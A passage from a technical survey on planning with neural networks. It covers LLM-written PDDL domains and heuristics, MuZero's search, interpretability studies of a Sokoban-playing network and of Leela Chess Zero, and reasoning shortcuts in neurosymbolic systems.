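The corrections relied on precise error messages, such as one naming the faulty line and the expected type. Writing one action at a time was the best compromise. With Claude Sonnet 4, this cost about 22 cents per domain, with no need to pay again for later tasks in the same domain.

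A domain file written by a language model may describe the wrong world even if a program can read it. Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 new domains by hand for *ALPSBench* to test for this. For the 16 easy and medium domains, they generated up to 100 plans per problem from both the model's version and the intended one, then checked whether each set of plans worked in the other version. Most of the models' files could be used to produce plans, but the best result was 5 matching domains out of 16, from GPT-5-mini.

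In the eight hardest domains, the most common fault was a version that allowed actions it should have ruled out, usually because a precondition was missing. English descriptions tend to cover an action's effects but omit its preconditions. Similarly, in the blocks world, an `unstack` action without `clear(x)` would let a planner take a block from the middle of a tower, and VAL would accept the plan because it uses the same faulty file.

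Models are also unreliable at finding such faults. When asked yes-or-no questions about whether an action contained an error, they raised false alarms in about 18% of all answers and missed errors in 5%. Missing statements were harder to spot than unnecessary ones. In the study with 100 domains, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed another model's actions and often recommended deleting necessary conditions, which lowered the precondition score from 65.9 to 55.2 out of 100.

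Neither study included the largest frontier models, which may already make fewer mistakes. The tests also gave the models a lot of help, including descriptions of the predicates. According to *TESS* (2026), most systems that use model-written PDDL still handle only small, classical problems and struggle with many objects.

### Search heuristics written as code

A mistake in the PDDL can make a plan wrong, but a mistake in a heuristic can only make the search slower or less successful. That makes heuristics a safer job for a language model. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, tried this in four stages:

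1. A language model receives the PDDL domain, two sample tasks and examples of heuristics for other domains.
2. It writes 25 different heuristics as Python functions.
3. A program tries all 25 on practice tasks and keeps the one that solves the most.
4. The planner uses that function for every new task in the domain, without calling the language model again.

For the blocks world, DeepSeek R1 wrote a function that adds 1 for each misplaced block and 2 for every block above it. In the three-block tower, A has two blocks above it and adds 5, while B has one and adds 3. The total of 8 is an overestimate, since the shortest plan has six steps. The plan is still valid, because the planner applies only legal actions and stops only at the goal.

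The researchers tested the functions on 720 competition tasks. They ran the functions in Pyperplan, a slow planner made for teaching, and compared the results with those of heuristics in Fast Downward, whose code is much faster.

| Heuristic | Planner | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pyperplan | 120 |
| FF | Pyperplan | 243 |
| FF | Fast Downward | 295 |
| Best standard heuristic | Fast Downward | 324 |
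| Learned from practice tasks | Fast Downward | 371 |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Pyperplan | 373 |

The practice tasks had at most 29 blocks and the test tasks had up to 488, so the functions worked on far larger tasks than those used to select them. The experiments cost about $7 in total. According to the team's conference slides, R1 solved 174 tasks when it wrote the plans itself, less than half as many as the planner solved with R1's heuristics.

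The advantage varied by domain. In Spanner, R1's functions solved 70 of 90 tasks, while each standard heuristic in the comparison solved 30. In Floortile, R1's functions solved only 4 tasks, fewer than the 10 that FF solved. Small models also struggled, and nearly two thirds of the functions from a 14-billion-weight version of R1 crashed on every practice task.

Unlike neural heuristics, these functions are short programs that a person can read and test. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) makes the same argument for a related system, in which the heuristic and the task are both written in ordinary Rust code. This design also handles problems that are hard to express in PDDL.

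### What remains of the case for hybrids

The strongest language models can now plan, so inability to plan is no longer a good reason to pair them with a planner. A better reason is that the two fail on different tasks. In the 2025 figures, GPT-5 and LAMA, a planner from 2010, each solved about 205 tasks, but they mostly excelled in different domains. Taking the better score in each domain and adding three Floortile tasks that only GPT-5 solved gives at least 257 tasks solved by one or the other. Someone who ran both and checked the plans would therefore have solved more tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model that solved 245.

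An efficient version would try the planner first, since its attempts take almost no compute, and call the language model only when the planner fails. Debnath and colleagues studied the opposite order, sending easy-looking tasks to the language model. Their planner could already solve every task, so the model could only lower the success rate. A model is worth trying on tasks like Spanner, where the planner gets stuck.

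The case for readability has also changed. In the competition tests, the language models worked from the same PDDL files as the planners, so a person could inspect the rules and the plan equally well whichever system produced the plan. The difference was in the search, because a planner can list every state it examined and a language model has no equally reliable record. Researchers have to examine the network itself to find out whether it carries out something like a search internally.

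In everyday use, though, people ask a language model for a plan in English, with no PDDL description of the problem. The plan may be excellent, but nobody can check it against explicit rules or change a rule and see what follows. Doing either requires a domain model, and if a language model writes it, a person still has to check it for now, especially for missing preconditions.

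## Planning without readable symbols: MuZero and a Sokoban network

A program can plan without a domain model that people can read. DeepMind's AlphaZero and MuZero search ahead before every move, but the states MuZero searches are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. DeepMind also trained a network to play the box-pushing game Sokoban without a search program, and other researchers later found plans inside networks of the same design.

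### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its network takes a position and produces two outputs, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the policy and the value. The policy gives a probability for each possible move. The value is the expected result of the game, from +1 for a win to −1 for a loss.

Always playing the most probable move would be purely reactive. AlphaZero instead uses both outputs to guide Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. Each round of this search, called a simulation, has three stages:

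1. From the current position, the program follows the most promising move at each point until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. It adds that position to the tree, and the network supplies a policy and a value for it.
3. It goes back along the path and updates the average value of every move on it.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the rule for the first stage. In state s, the program picks the move a with the highest total of

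Q(s,a) + P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)) · [c₁ + log((N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

Q(s,a) is the average value from simulations through that move, scaled to between 0 and 1. P(s,a) is the network's probability for the move. N(s,a) is the number of simulations through it, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s. With c₁ at 1.25 and c₂ at 19,652, the bracket stays close to 1.25 in a search of normal length. Q favors moves that have turned out well, and the rest of the formula favors moves with a high P(s,a) that the search has seldom tried.

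Suppose a position has two legal moves and the program has run 100 simulations from it.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations so far | 80 | 20 |
| Average value, Q | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Network's probability, P | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Rest of the formula | 0.108 | 0.179 |
| Total | 0.658 | 0.679 |

The next simulation goes through B, although A has the better average. If that simulation ends in a position worth 0.08, B's average falls to (20 × 0.50 + 0.08) / 21 = 0.48. B's total is now 0.652 and A's is 0.659, so the search returns to A. When the simulations run out, the program chooses its real move based on how many simulations each move received, which here clearly favors A.

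AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted its network to predict the search's move probabilities and the result of each game, so a better search produced a better network, which guided a better search. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero started with no chess knowledge except the rules. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, it won 28 and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

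### MuZero's unnamed states

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game for three things: to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero learns a replacement for all three. Its model has three parts:

- s⁰ = h(what the program has observed) gives a starting state.
- r, s′ = g(s, a) gives the reward and the next state for a possible action a.
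- p, v = f(s) gives a policy and a value for any state.

The training program takes a stretch of a game MuZero has played and runs the model forward five steps along the same moves. It then adjusts all three parts together so that the predicted rewards, values and policies match what the game and the search produced. The training doesn't require a state to resemble a board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the states have "no semantics of environment state" attached to them.

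MuZero is therefore harder to read than AlphaZero, even though the two search in nearly the same way. Every state in AlphaZero's tree is a legal position that a person could set up on a board. In MuZero's tree, a person can still read the moves along a branch and how often the search tried them, but each state is a list of numbers. MuZero's design doesn't include a decoder like the one that turned Latplan's unnamed bits into pictures. Some branches may also contain illegal moves, because the program rules these out only in the current position and relies on the network to give them low probabilities further down the tree.

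### How much the search adds

In Go, MuZero's learned model worked as well for search as AlphaZero's exact rules, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than the searches used in training. Search helped much less across 57 Atari games, where scores rose slightly as the number of simulations per move increased to about 100, then levelled off. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go.

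MuZero also played Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to taking the policy's top-ranked action, but that policy had learned from searches. A network of the same size trained on Ms. Pac-Man by Q-learning, without search, learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. That test also changed what the network learned to predict, so search may not explain the whole gap. Over all 57 games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of the human testers' level. The best earlier system, which had no model to search with, reached 1,921%.

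### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero's tree shows which continuations the program prefers, but the reasons are in the network that supplies the values. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for them in the network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given position. They represented a concept as a list of weights v, one for each unit. For every step of a continuation that AlphaZero preferred, they required

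v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ stands for the activations at that step and z⁻ for the activations at the same step of a weaker continuation. The weighted sum of the activations must therefore be at least as high along the preferred line as along the weaker one. Among the lists of weights that met this condition, a program chose the one with the smallest total weight, which leaves most units out.

This produced many candidate concepts, which the researchers filtered in two steps. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, using positions that illustrated it, and discarded the 97.6% that failed this test. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games described those concepts as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

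In the final test, four grandmasters each tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of puzzles, studied its calculations for those puzzles, and then tried a new set based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles each for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the fourth player improved by one puzzle, and the four players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is encouraging, but no comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles, and the second set may have been easier.

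In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move that left a weakness near the opponent's king, planning to retreat the bishop afterwards. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the retreat square. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's calculations, and two of four new ones afterwards. Another concept, which involved valuing space above captured pieces, apparently wasn't learned. A player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected it in a later one.

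The concepts still have no names. Schut and colleagues describe them through examples and links to familiar ideas such as space and recapturing. The grandmasters learned to apply some of what the network had learned, but nobody produced a rule that could go into a domain model.

### A Sokoban player with no planner

AlphaZero and MuZero both use a search program that engineers built. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on Sokoban without such a program, the rules of the game, or a way to simulate moves. Each level had four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 grid.

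The network, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has three layers. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and this memory carries over from one move to the next. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times. Each layer updates a square's numbers using those of the neighbouring squares, so information can spread across the board. The network was trained with ordinary deep reinforcement learning.

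After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of new levels from the standard set. A large ordinary network solved 96%, and a network whose structure imitates a planning algorithm solved only 56%. This result supports Sutton's preference for general methods over built-in structure. On the hardest levels, however, an explicit tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94% in ten hours, while a variant of DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

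The agent also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start of each level. A fixed reaction to the board would not improve with delay. Guez and colleagues took this improvement, the agent's success on new levels, and its ability to learn from limited data as signs of planning. But all three signs concern behaviour, and a large collection of learned shortcuts might produce them too.

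### Reading the plan with a probe

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC agent. They used probes, small formulas trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. For every square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it: up, down, left, right or never. It gave each answer k a score

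l = w_k · g

where g is the square's 32 numbers in one layer and w_k is a list of 32 weights for that answer. The answer with the highest score won. The researchers trained the probe on recorded games, in which they could look up what the agent did later. A second probe predicted the agent's own steps in the same way.

Both probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although some were missing. Over the first few moves, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one example, a short route turned out to be blocked and a longer one replaced it.

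Extra time improved these routes. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, giving the network 15 more runs through its layers, the arrows matched its later moves more closely. Copies of the network saved during training began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the arrows had become accurate.

### Why changing the plan is better evidence

A successful probe shows that activations contain information about future moves. However, the network may not use that information, and a powerful probe may compute the plan itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) guards against the second problem by using a probe that predicts every step of a plan at once, because a probe that predicted one step at a time could use its earlier predictions to make the later ones fit. Bush's probes had only 160 weights each, too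 few to do much planning.

To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it and see what the agent does. Bush and colleagues did this by adding a probe's weights to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + w_k

They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the weights for "never" on the squares of the short route and, at the start of the long route, the weights for the direction the agent would need to take. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with how often it did so when they added random weights of similar size.

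| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent still solved these levels, so the change had redirected its play rather than simply breaking it. But the levels were easy. The researchers made 25 designs of each type by hand, then rotated and mirrored them to get 200.

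In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran similar tests on difficult levels. Their box probe predicted more than 90% of pushes even 50 steps in advance. The next table compares how well four probes predicted the future with how often changing the activations changed the agent's action to match. The prediction score penalizes both missed and invented moves. The last column counts a success if any of the alternative directions or targets worked.

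| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Effect, average | Effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target fills next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The effects give good evidence only that the network plans with the box routes, although the prediction scores alone might suggest that it also plans with the agent's route and the order of the boxes. The low figures for those two don't prove that the network ignores them, because the researchers changed one square at a time and left contradictory information on the others.

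The same study explained why the agent often walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. The plan was usually poor when a circle began, and it improved faster during circles than at comparable moments in other games. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. Training had apparently favored walking in circles because it gave the network more time to complete a plan before a push that couldn't be undone.

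### How the network builds its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, members of the same group, examined all 96 of the network's channels and found that they could read the plan without a probe. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers across the whole board. Many channels stood for a direction. If the "down" channel is high on a square, a box on that square will be pushed down.

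Suppose a box has to go two squares down and two squares right. The network builds the route in four overlapping stages:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets raise the direction channels on the squares around them.
2. Other weights copy a high value to the next square in the same direction, or more weakly around a corner. The route grows from both ends.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.
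4. If two routes remain, such as down-then-right and right-then-down, each suppresses the other where they conflict, and the slightly stronger one wins.

The copying weights encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of what a PDDL operator would specify, though the network was not given that rule. The network also does not store route length as a number. The agent prefers short routes mainly because they connect to the box sooner.

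The researchers tested this account by erasing what selected channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 channels that hold routes lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Interventions on the box channels changed the agent's next action 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than interventions with the 2024 probe. The researchers also multiplied the copying weights by 1.4, an edit that would be hard to find without knowing what those weights do. A network trained only on 10-by-10 boards then solved a 40-by-40 level.

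Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The 2024 paper counted a program as searching only if it generated several plans, evaluated them and picked the best, and it reported with low confidence that DRC doesn't do this. The 2025 paper found competing routes and a way of choosing between them, which comes much closer to meeting that definition, though 21 of the 96 channels still have no label.

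### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied its policy network without the tree search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. To choose the knight move for the right reason, the network needs some information about the rook move that follows.

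The researchers replaced the network's activations on single squares with those from a slightly altered board. Doing this on the square of the player's second move, h4 in the example, was enough on average to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential unrelated square would have cut it only to about 37%. A probe could also identify the second move 92% of the time.

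These results cover 22,500 puzzles, chosen from 900,000 because Leela solved them and a weaker network did not. They show that the network looks ahead in some hard positions, and Jenner and colleagues claim no more than that. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and processes more than one continuation, but that this varies a great deal with the position.

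The network can find the right move internally and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move, often a sacrifice, but the final output was a different move, usually a quieter one. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. When the researchers pushed its activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of them.

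Leela's normal tree search could correct many of these mistakes by comparing the positions that different moves lead to. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models write one token at a time, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, can plan a rhyme before it starts the line. After a line ending in "grab it", the model's activations represented "rabbit" before it had written any of the next line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

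Several papers test how general this is. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposes much simpler tests for rhyming and question answering. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) replicates the rhyme result on open models and reports that a standard family of methods, which worked for finding stored facts, failed to find the plan.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that a model plans a future word only if its representation of that word causes it to write both the word and the words that lead up to it. Decoding the word from the model isn't enough to show this. In a sentence about the capital of Texas, for example, a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", but this counts as planning only if the representation also helps produce the "is" before "Austin". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that a model can contain decodable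 information about its later output without using it as a plan. Whether a model uses this information seems to depend on its size and design.

### What this does to the two complaints

DRC goes straight from the board to an action, as do the networks that critics called strictly reactive, yet it forms a plan, revises it and acts on it. The first complaint is therefore wrong as a general statement about neural networks. But DRC learned to plan in only one game, with a structure that suits grids and up to a billion steps of practice. Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

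The complaint about opacity has weakened less. DRC is a favorable case for interpretation because it has only 1.29 million weights and its memory is laid out like the board, so researchers knew where to look. Even so, the detailed account of its plans came six years after the agent. Leela has 109 million weights, and researchers can explain parts of its choice in selected puzzles. The rhyme studies explain how a model prepares for one word.

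These studies recover mostly the network's plan and, for DRC, a fragment of its domain model. This plan is a less reliable guide to the next action than a hybrid's written plan. For example, someone who found the winning sacrifice in Leela's middle layers would often have predicted the wrong move.

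## When a symbol does not mean what its name says

The researchers who found plans inside the Sokoban network had to work out what each channel stood for. A hybrid's symbols usually come with English names, so readers can easily skip that step, which is risky when a network has learned the symbols from examples. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that a hybrid can give almost perfect answers while nearly all its symbols are wrong.

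Marconato's team studied classifiers rather than planners. In these systems, a network turns an image into concepts, such as "red light" or "the digit 4", which correspond to a planner's predicates. Fixed rules then turn the concepts into an answer. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so engineers usually train such systems on the final answers alone. Training adjusts the network until the rules give the right answers, but it cannot distinguish correct concepts from wrong ones that lead to the same answers. The team calls it a reasoning shortcut when the network reaches the right answers through wrong concepts. A planner could have the same problem if its network learned predicates only from whether plans succeeded.

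### A car that stops for the wrong reason

Suppose a car has one rule: stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go. Its network has learned to output "red light" for both.

| In the image | Network's output | Action | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Stop |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Stop |

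The car always does the right thing, but when it stops for a pedestrian at a green light, it gives the false explanation that the light is red. More training images would not help, because the table already covers every case.

Now an engineer puts the same network into an ambulance and changes the rule. In an emergency, the ambulance may pass a red light, but it must still stop for pedestrians. A pedestrian steps into the road, and the network outputs "red light" but not "pedestrian", so the ambulance drives on. The new rule is correct, and the program applies it correctly.

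When a vision-language model misreads a scene, the plan often fails and somebody notices, but a shortcut causes no failures until the rules or the surroundings change. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a shortcut also undermines formal checks. An engineer could validly prove that the car stops whenever `pedestrian` is true, but the proof would not protect the people this network labels as red lights. A shortcut does no harm to someone who only needs correct answers under the original rules.

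### Counting the wrong meanings

Let g be the true concepts in an image, and let β(g) be the answer the rules give for them. Let α(g) be the concepts the network outputs when the truth is g. The remapping α is a shortcut if it changes at least one g and

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

In the driving example, g has four values. "Neither" has to stay "neither", because it is the only one that leads to "go". Each of the other three can turn into any of those three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings that always produce the right action. One of them is correct and 26 are shortcuts. For a real driving dataset with 21 concepts, the formula in Marconato and colleagues' 2023 paper gives a number with about 900 digits. These counts assume that the network could learn any remapping, and they don't measure how likely each one is to be learned.

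A small arithmetic task shows how a second set of answers can remove a shortcut. The network reads handwritten digits one at a time, and the training data contain only three sums: 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. From the first sum, the network must read the image of a 0 as either 0 or 1. Each choice settles all the other digits:

| Image | Correct reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
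| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |

The shortcut gets every sum right, since 1 + 0 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 4 = 4. If the network also has to output the product of each pair, the shortcut fails because it gives 1 × 1 = 1 for 0 × 2, and only the correct reading is left.

Shortcuts are easy to overlook. A network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets the correct sum, 9, and product, 20, yet the 2025 overview states that sums and products together leave only the correct reading for the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries and treats shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem, a search for values that meet a set of conditions. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides test tasks and a way to check them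 for shortcuts before anyone trains a network.

### Experiments on digits and street scenes

The 2023 experiments compared three ways of training with rules. DeepProbLog sums the probabilities of all concept combinations that lead to the right answer. Semantic Loss penalizes concepts that conflict with the answer, and another small network produces the answer. Logic Tensor Networks apply the rules to graded truth values.

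In the first test, the systems learned to add two handwritten digits from examples of all 100 possible pairs. Among systems that read both digits at once and gave nearly perfect answers, between 83% and 100% had learned a shortcut, depending on the method. When the network had to read each digit separately, none of the systems learned a shortcut. Pairs of equal digits prevent the shortcut in this case. Two images of a 4 must add up to 8, so a network that reads them separately has to read each one as 4.

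A second test used only 16 of the 100 pairs, none of which combined an even digit with an odd one. Shortcuts returned even though the network read each digit separately. It could read 4 as 5 and 8 as 7, for example, and still get 12. Solving the equations for these sums gives 36 possible readings of the ten digits, only one of them correct. (The paper counts 49.)

The F1 scores below are out of 100 and penalize both missed and false detections. In the last two columns, the systems also received labels for every 4 and 9. The entropy penalty pushes the network to use all ten digits about equally often.

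| Method | Answers | Digits | Digits, with labels | Digits, with labels and entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 88.0 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 21.5 | 41.5 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 98.6 |

Labels for 4 and 9 hardly helped two of the three methods, although in theory they are enough for the sums to determine all the other digits. The theory describes the best possible solution, which training doesn't always reach. Semantic Loss has a further problem, since its extra network can learn to turn wrong digits into right answers.

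The third test used 16,000 frames from real driving videos. DeepProbLog had to choose among four actions, such as stopping or turning left, using 21 concepts such as a green light or a clear road.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

An engineer who looked only at the actions would pick one of the first two systems, which have the worst concepts. Shortcuts don't explain all the errors, because even with concept labels the score reached only about 60. Some concepts must be hard to recognise or badly labelled. The researchers found poor labels for the concepts behind left turns.

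### What the remedies cost

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. For the driving videos, this requires 21 judgements on each of 16,000 frames, or 336,000 in all, and it lowered the score for actions by about three points.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tried to manage with far fewer labels. Their network turns each image into a point in space, and the average of the labelled points for a concept becomes its prototype. The probability that a new image x shows concept c depends on the distance between its point z and the prototype m_c:

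p(c | x) ∝ exp(−‖z − m_c‖²)

Images that look alike therefore tend to get the same concept, even when a shortcut would also satisfy the rules. In the test with 16 pairs of digits, one labelled image per digit raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4 to 96. Ordinary training on the same ten images and more than 150 altered copies reached only 55.

Street scenes were much harder. With 126 labelled frames, the concept score rose from 8 to 16, and its variation between runs was about as large as the average. Andolfi and Giunchiglia count this among their significant improvements, but explanations built from such concepts would be unreliable. Their setup differs from the 2023 one, so the two sets of driving scores are not comparable. The method also needs examples of nearly every concept. In a task with coloured shapes, leaving one concept without a label cut DeepProbLog's score from 94 to 65.

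Training on several tasks that share concepts can teach a system the intended concepts without concept labels. In the 2023 experiments, systems that learned only the three sums from the arithmetic example had concept scores of about zero, while those that learned sums and products together scored between 98 and 100. This requires a second set of answers, and somebody has to find a task that separates the confused concepts. For the car, emergency driving would be such a task, because the right action depends on whether the obstacle is a person or a light.

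A less demanding remedy is to make the system rebuild the image from its concepts, as an autoencoder does. The system then can't merge two concepts, because the merged concept would not show which of the two to draw. This would leave five of the 26 driving shortcuts, the ones that only swap meanings. A person can sometimes repair a swap by renaming the symbols, but renaming can't separate pedestrians from red lights once the network has merged them. However, rebuilding a street scene is much harder than redrawing a digit, and the penalty did not help in the test with 16 pairs.

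Where shortcuts remain, the system can at least show which concepts are doubtful. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes a method that trains several networks on the same task and rewards them for assigning concepts differently. One network might label every pedestrian "red light", while another labels every red light "pedestrian". Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for both concepts, but high confidence for "green light" because the networks agree on it.

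A single ordinary network can't easily express this kind of doubt, because it usually gives each concept a separate probability. If it gave "pedestrian" and "red light" independent probabilities of 50%, there would be a 25% chance of neither, and so, under the rules, a 25% chance of driving on. According to Marconato and colleagues' overview, five to ten networks are enough in practice. A newer method, NeSyDM, gets similar or better results from a single diffusion model. Neither method removes the shortcut, but engineers can use either one to choose which concepts to label first, so they need fewer labels.

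### Shortcuts in agents and learned rules

Agents that act over many steps can learn shortcuts too. The overview describes a game in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, and then go to a door, while avoiding lava. The pickaxe and the gem play the same role in this task, so the agent can swap their symbols and still play perfectly. The swap causes trouble only when a later task requires one of the two objects in particular.

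*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes another kind of failure, in which a network satisfies a rule trivially. For example, a network that never outputs "pedestrian" can't break the rule "when there is a pedestrian, stop". Andreoni's team had to prevent the same failure in their grid worlds. The risk is greatest when the rules provide most of the training signal.

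When a system learns its rules as well as its concepts, errors in the two can cancel out. The overview reports that these joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Labeling concepts also helps less against them, because a system can have accurate concepts and still learn the wrong rules.

Large pretrained models may reduce the problem. They have learned from huge numbers of images with captions that work somewhat like concept labels, so a vision-language model is generally unlikely to confuse pedestrians with traffic lights. The overview still advises caution, because studies from 2025 found that such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. Newer models probably do better, but an engineer would still have to check the concepts a planner uses.

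### Do the explanations help people?

Even when every symbol is correct, a readable plan is useful only if people can do something with it. Most research on this comes from classical planning, where people write the symbols.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book from Kambhampati's group, treats an explanation as a way to correct a person's picture of the task. In one study, participants with an incomplete floor map watched a simulated robot move through a building. They judged whether the robot's plans would work and whether they were the best possible, and lost part of their reward for wrong answers. They could ask for explanations, which supplied missing map details. Most participants judged the plans correctly and found the explanations easy to understand. In another study, people explained plans themselves, and most of their explanations matched types that the group's methods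 produce.

Other studies measured what people prefer. In *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), participants read a dialogue in which one person suggests an impossible change to a delivery plan. They chose between an explanation that named a necessary step nobody could achieve, the same explanation with one failed plan as an example, and a list of three failed plans. Of 39 people, 37 chose one of the first two, which the researchers counted as concise. Random choices would have given about 26, so the preference is clear, but it doesn't show that these people understood the problem better.

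*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) presents a tool for people who want to change a plan. A user asks why the plan lacks some property, and the tool shows which other properties the plan would lose by gaining it. For example, delivering one parcel first might make it impossible to deliver another on time. A first user study suggested that such answers are useful.

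*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system in which language models translate a user's question for the planner and put the planner's formal answer into ordinary English. In a pilot study, people without training often struggled to formulate questions. The translation also adds an opaque step, where a language model could misstate a correct answer.

The user may also not understand the planner's terms. Sreedharan, Kambhampati and colleagues have built explanations from concepts that users specify themselves, and tried them on Montezuma's Revenge and Sokoban. The agent's own model doesn't have to be readable. But a program still has to recognise these concepts in the game, and it can also apply a familiar word to the wrong thing.

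None of the studies of hand-programmed planners tested whether people notice a false symbol, since they gave participants true explanations to use. A passenger who is wrongly told that the car stopped for a red light can look out of the window and see a pedestrian, but an engineer who reads the same explanation in a log can't. Direct evidence for hybrid planners with learned symbols is scarce, and Stan and colleagues found in their review that researchers seldom test symbolic explanations on people. A direct test would show people a mix of correct explanations and false ones from a system with a known shortcut, and count how many of the false ones they catch.
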